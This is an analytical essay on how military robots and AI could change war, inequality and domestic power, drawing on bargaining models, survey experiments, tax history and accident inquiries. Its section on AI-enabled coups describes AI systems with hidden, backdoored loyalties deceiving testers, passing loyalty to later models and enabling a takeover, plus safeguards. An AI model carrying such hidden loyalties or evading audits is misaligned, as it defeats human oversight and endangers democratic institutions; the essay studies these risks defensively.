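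Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 points to each, and the stronger has an 80% chance of winning it by force. Its losses in a war fought with soldiers would equal 30 points, so fighting is worth 80 − 30 = 50 to it, and it will accept any deal worth at least 50. The weaker state's leaders fear casualties less, so they count their losses as only 10 points. Fighting is worth 20 − 10 = 10 to them, and they would give up as much as 90 to avoid it. Both states therefore do better with a deal that gives the stronger state between 50 and 90 than with war. If robots cut the stronger state's losses from 30 points to 10, fighting is worth 70 to it, and the range shrinks to between 70 and 90.

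The two states can still reach a deal, but the weaker one can now keep at most 30 points instead of 50. There is also less room for error. If the weaker state wrongly thinks its enemy has only a 50% chance of winning, it expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting and will give up no more than 60. Sixty points would have satisfied an enemy that had to send soldiers, but not one that can send robots, so the same mistake now leads to war. Even if wars don't become more common, weak states could suffer because they might accept worse terms to avoid fighting.

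Gartzke expects conflicts to become more frequent but less decisive. A government shows how much it cares about winning when it risks its soldiers' lives. If it sends robots instead, its enemy may reasonably hope to outlast it, and the war drags on. But he also says many of these wars might never happen, because the weaker side often backs down when the other is obviously stronger, and rich economies can usually buy what they want from abroad more cheaply than they can conquer it.

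### What robots would add to air power

Rich states could fight some wars at very little risk to their own troops before they had many robots. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, mostly from crewed aircraft. Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, calls this the first war in which the US military had no combat deaths. He counts 40 American military deaths in the first six months in Afghanistan, and 139 in Iraq between the invasion in March 2003 and President Bush's "Mission Accomplished" speech that May. By August 2012, the totals had risen to 1,961 in Afghanistan and 4,422 in Iraq. Nearly all of these deaths came after the old governments had fallen, when soldiers had to patrol roads and guard bases.

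Flying drones therefore increase a rich state's freedom of action less than robots that could do the work of infantry would. Armies don't yet have such robots in significant numbers.

Low risk to a country's own troops can already weaken legal limits on war. American law requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. When the bombing of Libya passed that limit in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the operation didn't count as hostilities, partly because it involved no American ground troops and little danger of American casualties. A government that invaded with robots instead of soldiers could make a similar argument.

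The effect also depends on how much a government fears losing soldiers. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous casualties, so robots might change decisions less in a government like Russia's than in one that voters can remove.

### Do drones raise public support for force?

If the argument is right, people should support an attack more readily when machines carry it out. Ordinary polls can't test this well. CNAS (2016), a Washington think tank, warned that polls on drones may only measure what Americans think of air strikes in general. The political scientist James Igoe Walsh made a similar complaint in The American Prospect and described his own experiment. He recruited 1,248 Americans online and randomly assigned each of them a made-up news story about planned strikes on terrorists, to find out whether people like drones because they spare American soldiers, are likely to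 succeed or kill few civilians. The participants were a convenience panel, chosen because they were easy to recruit, so they may not represent the whole country.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, compared reactions to drone strikes with reactions to attacks by ground troops, and found more support for force when drones were used. But people who read about a drone strike may assume that the target is somewhere too dangerous for soldiers. If so, the two groups in the experiment were imagining different missions as well as different weapons. Walsh tried to remove this problem in a 2020 study with McDonald, which repeated the comparison in three experiments. They told participants that the weather had determined whether the military used drones or troops, and support no longer differed between the two. FORRT's entry on the book, part of an online atlas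 of repeated studies, lists this as the only replication of the book's result and marks it as failed.

This seriously weakens the claim that voters will readily support any war that robots fight. It weakens the broader argument less, because both versions of the experiment ask people to compare drones with troops on a given mission, but a leader may be choosing between drones and doing nothing because the mission is too dangerous for troops. The experiments also measure support before anyone has died. If robots protect public support mainly by preventing the steady losses that turn people against a long war, an experiment based on a single news story wouldn't detect this.

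The public also cares about more than its own soldiers' safety. The survey experiment in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) varied how countries used strikes and what constraints they accepted. Neither factor alone explained whether people considered a strike legitimate.

### More strikes, but more wars?

There is good evidence that drones have led to more strikes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, counted 563 American strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen during Barack Obama's two terms, against 57 under George W. Bush. Most were drone strikes. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, notes that states can use drones where they would not consider sending crewed aircraft, for example to kill selected people in countries with which they are not at war. But American strikes in Pakistan had almost stopped by 2018, even though drones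 had improved, so politics also mattered.

The evidence that drones cause more wars is much weaker. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the highest number since its records began in 1946. But most were fought within a single country, often for reasons that long predate drones. Governments that expect a war are also more likely to buy drones, so even if countries with drones fight more, that wouldn't show that drones are the cause. A convincing study would have to compare countries that faced similar threats but acquired drones at different times.

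More wars might not always be bad. *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry* (Simpson, 2015) mentions an argument by Beauchamp and Savulescu that drones could make states more willing to stop atrocities abroad. The deaths of 18 American soldiers in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993 helped persuade the United States to leave Somalia and made it much more reluctant to intervene in Rwanda the following year, when militias and soldiers killed hundreds of thousands of people. A government with capable robots might have intervened, but it might also have used them in places where it had no good reason to. The argument that robots lower the threshold for war applies equally to both kinds of intervention.

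### May a soldier kill someone who poses no threat?

Soldiers in war are allowed to kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong, including conscripts who never wanted to fight. One traditional justification is that soldiers on each side threaten those on the other, so all of them kill in self-defence. *War Between Corporate Subjects* (Library of Social Science, 2015) states that "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill." A drone operator thousands of miles away does not risk being killed by the enemy soldiers he targets.

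The American legal scholar Paul Kahn concluded in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that a state that can fight without risk loses the usual moral justification for combat and must act as a police force instead. Every army tries to protect its own soldiers, but in Kahn's view an army that succeeded completely would lose its right to kill. Simpson explains that police may kill only to stop someone who is endangering a life at that moment, and must otherwise try to arrest suspects and bring them to trial, whereas soldiers may bomb an outpost even if nobody inside is about to attack.

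The main reply is that a state has a duty to spare its own troops. The philosopher Bradley Strawser, whom Olsthoorn quotes, argues that nobody should order a subordinate to take a lethal risk that doesn't help achieve a good goal. It follows that if a drone can do the job as well as a pilot, the state must use the drone. This seems right, but Strawser's duty applies only to justified missions, and he excludes means that make the world worse. So his principle is about how a government should fight a just war, not whether having drones will tempt it into unjust ones.

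Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend almost the opposite. They think states should never send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence on the same battlefield, so that a state that attacks still risks its own soldiers' lives. This might well restrain leaders, but it would do so by exposing soldiers to avoidable danger, and soldiers don't decide whether to go to war.

Kahn's argument also relies on too narrow an idea of self-defence, because people may kill to protect others as well as themselves. A drone operator who kills a gunner shelling a town is protecting its inhabitants, even though the gunner can't hurt the operator. The paradox is more troubling when the weaker army threatens nobody outside its own country and is only resisting an invasion. But Simpson points out that Kahn's solution fits this case badly, since it would treat the defenders as criminals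 and the invaders as police, although the invaders have no right to use force.

Simpson also doubts that policing would save lives. If a weaker state's troops were gathering near a border to attack, police rules would forbid the stronger state from bombing them in advance. It would have to wait for the attack or go in to arrest people who are ready to fight, and either could cause more deaths than a quick battle. He thinks this objection would fail if soldiers became so well protected that they could make arrests safely. He has physically enhanced soldiers in mind, but the same should apply to robots that can capture people, because if a robot could disarm a gunman without endangering anyone, its owner would have little excuse for killing the gunman.

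### Who takes on the risk?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons if they redistribute risk fairly, and think some will. NATO's way of fighting in Kosovo arguably failed this test. Olsthoorn reports that about 500 civilians died, and cites the military ethicist Martin Cook, who observed that flying lower would have made the bombing more precise but put the crews in greater danger. The sociologist Martin Shaw calls this way of fighting risk transfer, because the attackers protect themselves at the expense of local people.

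Drones can reduce this conflict between the safety of pilots and civilians. With nobody on board, a drone can fly low and slowly and send back detailed pictures. Its operator is in no danger, so may be less likely to act out of panic or revenge. If a government is going to attack a particular target anyway, a drone could easily be the safest weapon for people nearby.

But the government might not have attacked without the drone. Andresen (2016), in *Putting Lethal Force on the Table*, argues that drones put more civilian lives at risk because they change which options governments consider. Suppose a drone strike kills an average of one civilian and a strike by crewed aircraft kills an average of three. If a government orders ten drone strikes where it would have risked only two crewed ones, ten civilians die instead of six, even though each strike kills fewer.

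Some of the harm may return to the richer state. A commander of the Pakistani Taliban claimed that every drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families, though he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Gartzke expects attacks on civilians to increase because an enemy that can't reach a state's soldiers has to find another way to hurt that state. The nearest victims would often be local people whom the enemy accuses of helping the foreigners, so poorer countries could suffer from the retaliation too.

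### Buying robots from someone else

Weaker states can buy drones too, and Iran, Turkey and China supply them abroad. The computers inside them are not especially rare. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its onboard computer performs 100 trillion operations per second, while the American export limits of 2023 started at 4,800 trillion, 48 times as much. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect good military data for training the software to be scarcer than chips.

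However, a buyer may still need the supplier's spare parts, software updates and communications. In September 2022, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend his Starlink satellite network's coverage to Crimea so that uncrewed boats could attack the Russian fleet there. He refused, which limited where Ukraine could use its own boats. States that rely on foreign parts for their drones, as Ukraine and Russia both do, can also be cut off by suppliers during a war. A state that makes most of its own equipment is much harder to pressure in this way.

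### What it costs to shoot down a drone

Defenders often spend far more to shoot down a drone than the attacker spent to build it. Politico reported in December 2023 that American warships in the Red Sea were firing missiles that cost up to $2.1 million each at drones launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The drones cost about $2,000 each.

That ratio makes the defence look worse than it was, because the missiles protected ships worth far more than $2.1 million, as well as the people on board. The United States can afford to keep firing such missiles for some time, but a hundred of them would cost $210 million, which is more than some poor countries spend on their armed forces in a year. Large drones can pose a similar problem. Kratos, the American manufacturer of the Valkyrie combat drone, has claimed that it can build several hundred a year for $2 million to $5 million each,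 according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. A defender who needed two $2.1 million missiles to shoot down one of the cheaper Valkyries would spend more than the attacker lost.

Weak states can improve these odds with cheaper defences. Ukraine's interceptor drones generally cost a few thousand dollars, while the long-range Russian drones they target cost tens of thousands. Suppose a $5,000 interceptor hits its target one time in four. Ukraine then spends an average of $20,000 to destroy each drone, which is less than the $35,000 an attack drone might cost to build. This is the best argument that robots can protect weaker countries, because a state could defend its cities without matching its enemy's spending.

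The advantage can disappear quickly, as it did when Russia switched to jet-powered drones. Ukraine had the engineers, factories and foreign money to develop new interceptors. Many poorer countries have none of these and would depend on someone selling them a working defence before the next attack.

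## Would armies without soldiers free rulers from their citizens?

Robots might also increase inequality within countries, because rulers would need fewer people to fight for them. Rulers' need for soldiers has often let ordinary people ask for something in return, or refuse to fight.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski built a theory of society on this dependence in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). According to a summary in Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he thought armies shape society mainly by determining who can use violence. His best-known idea is the military participation ratio, the share of the population that the armed forces use in war. Andreski expected societies with a high ratio to be more equal, because a state that needs most of its men to fight has to keep them willing, and they have the weapons and training to resist if it doesn't. Where a few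 hundred armoured horsemen can defeat a much larger force of peasants, the horsemen can keep most of the harvest.

North Korea seems to contradict Andreski. More than a million of its roughly 26 million people are in uniform, yet it is one of the most repressive states in the world. He partly allowed for such cases by treating obedience to a central authority as a separate factor. Serving in the army probably gives ordinary people leverage only if they can also organise, vote or disobey.

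### Mass war and taxes on the rich

In *Taxing the Rich* (2015), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tested a narrower version of this idea by comparing top income tax rates in 20 countries between 1800 and 2013. Mass mobilisation for war was associated with a top rate about 17 percentage points higher in a model that compares each country with itself over time, and about 15 points higher in one that accounts for the country's previous tax rate. Giving all men the vote had no such effect. The 17-point estimate has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the real effect could easily be half as large or well above 20 points.

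In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage found the same pattern in inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000. Juliana Londoño Vélez also concluded that war rather than democracy produced progressive income taxes (her abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?*, 2015). She counted wars in which more than 2% of the population served. Her result isn't fully independent because she used some of Scheve and Stasavage's data.

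Scheve and Stasavage attribute the increase to people's sense of fairness. Conscription demanded a sacrifice from young men, most of whom weren't rich, so it seemed fair to demand one from the rich as well. Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, trade unions and the left called for the "conscription of wealth", and the government introduced an income tax bill in July. In Britain, someone with an income of £10,000 paid 8% of it in tax in 1913 and 42.5% in 1918. For someone on £100, the share rose only from 5.4% to 9.9%.

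The countries in the worst financial trouble weren't the ones that taxed the rich, so governments' need for money in wartime doesn't explain the taxes. Nor did the taxes depend on the fighting ruining the rich and leaving them too weak to object, because Britain and the United States, which suffered limited destruction, responded to mobilisation as strongly as France did. If Scheve and Stasavage are right, a war between robots could cost just as much without leading to the same taxes, since nobody could complain that the poor were dying while the rich kept their money.

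Elections may have mattered too. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's models, mobilisation raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point elsewhere. In another model, the increases were about 16 and 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The historian Walter Scheidel made the much broader claim in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that throughout history only mass-mobilisation war, violent revolution, state collapse and deadly epidemics have greatly reduced inequality. In Japan, for example, the richest 1% received about 20% of reported income in 1938 and about 6% in 1945. But wartime controls, inflation and bombing all hurt Japan's rich, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the leverage of ordinary soldiers.

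Other researchers think the link between military service and equality is less reliable. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries and concluded that mass war raises taxes on the rich only when elites lack the resources to prevent it. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) objects that comparing national tax rates can't establish whether conscripts' demands caused taxes on the rich to rise. Yagil Levy, who studies how citizens exchange military service for rights, treats the participation ratio as only one of five variables that affect what they get in return.

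### What happened as armies shrank

Mass armies were a fairly recent invention. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, measured the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army of millions would soon have starved, because it had to feed itself from the surrounding land or bring supplies by wagon. Armies became much larger after 1859, when France made the first major use of railways in combat, and states could eventually mobilise 10% of their population. Armies shrank again after about 1970, as cruise missiles and other precise weapons made it easier to attack from a distance. The three researchers are less sure about the effect of missiles than about that of railways, partly because states that already wanted smaller armies may have been keener to acquire missiles.

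The great powers therefore needed fewer soldiers decades before AI could replace any. Over the same period, top tax rates fell in many rich countries. The American rate was 91% for most of the 1950s and is now 37%. The richest 1% of Americans also receive a larger share of income than they did in the 1970s, though economists disagree about how much larger. Scheve and Stasavage think the case for taxing the rich weakened once politicians could no longer appeal to an unequal sacrifice in war. They found no correlation between top income tax rates and restrictions on moving capital abroad, which counts against the common view that globalisation forced the cuts. But smaller armies can't fully explain these changes, because inequality rose much less in France than in the United States, although France gave up conscription too.

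But democracy spread while these armies were shrinking. Spain, Poland and dozens of other countries became democracies between the mid-1970s and 2000. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained a democracy. *Wealth Inequality and Democracy* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2017) found no automatic link between democracy and equally distributed wealth, which is consistent with citizens losing some economic leverage but keeping their votes.

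This record is reassuring about small armies, but it provides little evidence about armies with no soldiers. A ruler with 100,000 professional troops can fight a war without the consent of the whole population, but still needs those troops to obey.

### When soldiers refuse

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out of the chamber, which Yoon denied. The soldiers didn't remove the legislators, 190 of them voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament.

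Refusing orders doesn't always prevent a crackdown. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and the army crushed the protests anyway.

Dictators also depend on the people around them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. So a dictator who could replace generals and guards with obedient machines would escape what has historically been the greater of these two dangers.

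### The argument that AI could make coups easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They define an AI-enabled coup as a seizure of power by one person or a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters. They argue that rulers and plotters now need many people, but that advanced AI will be able to replace those people. They also argue that the replacements may obey whoever controls them, and that the usual checks may fail to prevent this.

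Rulers and plotters need many people today. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people, and used even more informers, to watch a population of 16 million. Coups need fewer people, and have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But even a few battalions include many people who might refuse to take part or warn the government. Forethought thinks this is why military coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

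The claim that AI can replace all these people is about the future. Forethought has in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's job. It estimates that by 2030 companies might be able to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each needed no more computation than a human brain. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. These numbers show that labour might become very cheap if the technology worked, but they aren't evidence that it will work by 2030.

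Forethought describes three ways in which a small group could gain control of this labour. One is open loyalty to a person in office. A president, as commander-in-chief, might insist that military robots obey presidential orders, and the designers might never settle what the robots should do if such an order is illegal. This could happen without a secret plot, because the army was in a hurry during a crisis.

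Another risk is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an army or ministry but secretly serves someone else, as a human spy does. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular signal makes them act differently. Forethought acknowledges that such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and that it would have been hard to put into a prominent model without colleagues noticing. It expects hidden loyalties to become easier to build in once AI does most AI research, because fewer people would be watching. An executive might then have one generation of AI systems build the same loyalty into the next.

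The third route is exclusive access to the most capable AI. A small group could use it to take over other people's military robots, design new weapons in secret or plan better than its opponents. The army wouldn't need to have bought any robots from the plotters. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties harder to find, because the people checking a system would have weaker AI than the people who built it.

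### One scenario from start to finish

Forethought imagines an American programme called Project Prometheus to show how these dangers might combine. In 2030 the US government puts its most advanced AI development under one authority and gives the director, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad powers. Once the AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. An AI adviser that only he can use recommends making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he orders this to be done.

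Each generation of AI passes this loyalty on to the next. The government tests the systems thoroughly, but Prometheus is so far ahead that nobody outside it can find the problem. Soon the military is using drones, tanks and communication networks that are secretly loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House. Military leaders can't override the robots, and Reeves declares himself head of state.

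People could have stopped Reeves at several points. Congress could have kept a second AI project running, with experts able to inspect his work. His researchers could have objected before he replaced them. The army could have bought from several suppliers, or kept human crews in the units near the capital. The scenario is only as likely as all these failures happening together, but they wouldn't be independent. Fear of losing a race to a foreign rival might well lead a government to centralise its AI work, neglect inspections and rush robots into service.

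Reeves would still have to govern after surrounding the White House, and judges, state governors, police officers and more than 300 million other people might ignore him. Forethought replies that strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work. That may be right, but then the scenario would require a largely automated economy as well as an automated army, and no country was close to having either in 2026.

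### How far machines had replaced infantry in Ukraine

In February 2026, Livingstone reported in the Defense News article *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines and the small crews controlling them were holding more and more of Ukraine's front line. Front-line units often had only 50% to 60% of their authorised soldiers, and some had 30%. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery did much of the work that infantry once did.

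These figures are further evidence that drones let an army hold a long front with few infantry, but much weaker evidence that an army can do without people. Zelensky said in January 2025 that Ukraine's forces numbered 880,000. Besides the infantry, they include drone pilots, mechanics, drivers and medics, and they depend on a large civilian workforce that builds the drones. Machines let Ukraine keep many of these people further from the enemy, but it still needed them. Its infantry was also thin because the army was short of people, by 300,000 according to analysts' estimates, and not because machines had made soldiers unnecessary.

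The shortage shows that soldiers still have some power over a state. Fedorov, then the defence minister, said in January 2026 that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave and about 2 million men were evading mobilisation. A government with fully autonomous robots could keep fighting without these men. Ukraine's government could replace only some of them, so it still had to persuade people to serve.

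Supply and repair limit a robot army in much the same way. Batteries run out and motors break, and the technicians who replace them can stop work. But this dependence on technicians is a better safeguard against a long dictatorship than against the coup that begins it. A coup may be over within a day, and robots charged and armed the night before wouldn't need a mechanic until it had succeeded. Robots could therefore make a coup easier long before they could operate for months without people. Assessments of this danger should count the robots held by guards and garrisons near the capital, as well as those fighting at the front.

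### Could machines refuse unlawful orders?

Engineers could try to build military robots that refuse to take part in a coup. Such robots might improve on human soldiers, who took part in more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A robot wouldn't need money, fear for its family or resent a civilian government. In countries where officers often seize power, well-designed robots could make coups less likely.

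But according to Forethought, designers had built existing military AI only to follow instructions, and left human operators to make sure the instructions were legal. A machine that makes its own legal judgements would be much harder to build. Some orders are plainly unlawful, such as shooting at peaceful protesters. But during a constitutional crisis, a president and a parliament may both claim to be acting legally, and the robot may not have the facts. Plotters could also use AI to write orders that look lawful. And an army may not want weapons that can refuse orders in wartime, especially if it worries about losing control of them.

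Forethought considers letting a committee interpret the rules, with AI systems trained to predict and follow its judgements. But if the systems always deferred to the committee, its members could use them to stage a coup themselves. Real courts can't do this so easily, because soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed all power for itself.

Human soldiers also decide separately whether to refuse, while machines that run the same software may all make the same choice. Suppose a coup needs ten units, and each human unit has a 30% chance of refusing. If their choices are independent, there is less than a 3% chance that all ten will obey. If one program controls all ten units instead, and has a 30% chance of rejecting the order as unlawful, there is a 70% chance that all ten will obey. Real officers watch one another, so their choices aren't fully independent, but even one refusal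 can give others the courage to refuse. Identical machines would have to refuse unlawful orders far more reliably than any single soldier to provide the same protection as a human army.

### Would rivals with AI stop a coup?

If several companies have equally good AI, none of them can easily deceive or overpower the others. Their systems could look for hidden loyalties in one another's products and defend government networks against attack. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with a single leading project. It expects the number of leading projects to fall as costs rise, and notes that as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led one difficult science benchmark. But three companies are enough to check one another if their AI stays about equally capable and they don't all supply the same customer.

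Competition between AI developers protects much better against a scheming company executive than against a president. A president who already commands the robots doesn't need better AI than everyone else, and a rival company's AI can't stop armed machines outside parliament unless it controls some force of its own. Protection then depends on whether anyone else has the authority and the means to countermand the president's orders.

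A president could also gain power gradually, without robot soldiers. Laws often go largely unenforced because a government has too few investigators and prosecutors, and cheap AI labour could let a leader enforce them against opponents only. AI systems could also replace civil servants who might have leaked an illegal order or refused to carry it out. And a government that could live on taxes from a few AI companies would depend less on taxes from ordinary people, as some oil-rich governments do now. That last danger is far from inevitable, because democratic institutions can survive a new source of government revenue if they are strong before it arrives. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one.

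### The proposed safeguards

Forethought's most direct proposal is that nobody should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup alone. An army could give each junior officer a small group of robots, so that a general could command a large force only through many human subordinates. Or it could let robots operate in large groups but require several people to approve their orders, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. Both would recreate some of the protection that human soldiers provide, but they would also slow an army down, and armies want autonomy largely for its speed. A government that felt threatened could easily decide to suspend the rules.

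Forethought more tentatively suggests a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. Human troops would then have to deal with any domestic uprising. The rule is simple, and ordinary people would notice if a government broke it. But robots can take over a parliament without firing a shot by blocking its doors, and a president could claim that the people inside were working for a foreign invader.

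To guard against hidden loyalties, governments could buy robots from several manufacturers, so that no single one could turn most of the army. This fails if the manufacturers all use the same company's AI to design or run their machines. Independent auditors could examine the AI itself, but they would need access to its inner workings and training data, and methods that could find what its makers had hidden. Developers could also divide the work between teams and record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which would reveal any later change but not corruption that happened before the model was finished. As a last resort, robots could have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation, but plotters could use it to disable robots still loyal to the government.

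Forethought wants companies to share powerful AI with several independent groups, including auditors and legislators from all major parties, so that no one has exclusive access. It accepts that military capabilities shouldn't spread widely, and wants several government bodies to oversee them instead. It also advises governments to avoid a single national AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, though it concedes that one could make theft by foreign states harder and reduce dangerous competition between companies. A government that fears China more than its own president may therefore choose a single project even though it makes a coup easier.

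A powerful leader could abolish all these measures. Forethought answers that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, because companies, courts and legislators would lose power and could resist. It also thinks many people would seize power only if it were easy, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent most attempts. This is plausible, since locks deter many thieves even though they don't stop determined ones. But democracies have to adopt the safeguards before anyone knows who would benefit from their absence.

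These proposals are meant for democracies. In an autocracy, the ruler would have to approve limits on their own power. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, expect authoritarian governments to be especially keen on autonomous forces, because they would depend less on soldiers who might challenge them. Russia and China also have shrinking working-age populations and may struggle to find recruits. Authoritarian rulers would still need engineers to build and update the machines, and an engineer with access to every robot in the army could be more dangerous to them than any general. A cautious dictator might keep human guards for that reason, at least until AI could replace the engineers too.

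## How do automated weapons kill by accident, and how often?

An automated weapon can kill the wrong people because a part breaks or its crew misreads a screen. Official investigators have reconstructed several such accidents in detail. The weapons were much simpler than today's AI drones, and people were operating them, so these cases mostly show how crews and automated equipment fail together.

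### The airliner over the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The plane had just left Bandar Abbas in Iran on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that can track many aircraft at once. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes and found that they disagreed on crucial points.

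The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. A sailor queried the approaching aircraft's transponder, a radio device that replies with an identifying code. He had to manually move the area his equipment listened to as the aircraft flew, but he left it on the airfield for almost 90 seconds. He picked up a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner never sent that code, which probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

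Another sailor then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although Aegis showed it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the report without checking it. Captain Will Rogers, who was busy with the gunboats, had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes when he decided to fire. The first missile hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

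Fogarty found no machine fault. He concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his computers. But this was difficult because the large screens Rogers used couldn't show altitude as it changed. Staffing was also a problem, since Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to a new role and an inexperienced one had taken over the old post. The crew also relied on one another's reports more than on their screens. Two medical specialists suggested that the sailor who reported the descent had become so sure of an attack that he unconsciously made the data fit.

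The armed forces were investigating themselves, which is a reason for caution. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held Iran mainly responsible, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the navy planned to discipline nobody. Crowe did not acknowledge until 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters. The finding about altitude is more credible than the verdict on blame, because it came from the ship's tapes and embarrassed the crew. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false altitude report may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it had settled the decision to fire.

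### Patriot missiles against allied jets

In 2003 American crews made almost the opposite mistake and trusted their Patriot air defence system too much. The US Army began developing Patriot in the 1960s to shoot down aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how the system became more autonomous as the army gave it more roles, including stopping missiles.

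During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. In early April, Patriot missiles also destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system classified the jet as a ballistic missile.

Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the Tornado had found that the Patriot battery misidentified the aircraft while following its rules for self-defence (Caplin, 2004). The Tornado's transponder had also failed, and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it had probably lost power while appearing to the aircrew to work normally. British investigators also blamed Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and its crews'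 training. US Central Command blamed the transponder and said the Patriot crew had followed its procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, which doesn't contradict the British criticism of the procedures themselves.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns. It found that the military's system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and its members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Communications were so weak that a battery could be almost alone on the battlefield. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the army had trained operators to trust its software. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had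 lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the sky.

Automatic operation would make sense during a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days the Patriot crews faced only nine enemy missiles, amid 41,000 flights by their own side. Suppose the software mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 10%, it would have to be wrong about fewer than one flight in 390,000. (This treats each flight as one chance of an error. Some flights never came near a Patriot, while several batteries may have tracked others repeatedly.)

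### The gun that killed its own soldiers

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla. The next day, the Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described a "wildly swinging, computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty. The story soon spread abroad as a case of a robot cannon running amok.

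The official account, given by defence minister Lekota (2007) in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, is much less like science fiction. He said eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, and their crews had set them to manual, a mode in which soldiers aim the barrels and clamp them in place. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left and fired 15 to 20 shots along the line of guns in less than a second.

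A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a connection broke between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa about an earlier pin failure in another country. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that the army and the police cleared the software and found no negligence. Richard Young, a defence technology expert, disagreed about negligence because he believed nobody had fitted the end-stops, which keep the gun from turning too far. If he was right, the soldiers' safety procedures also failed.

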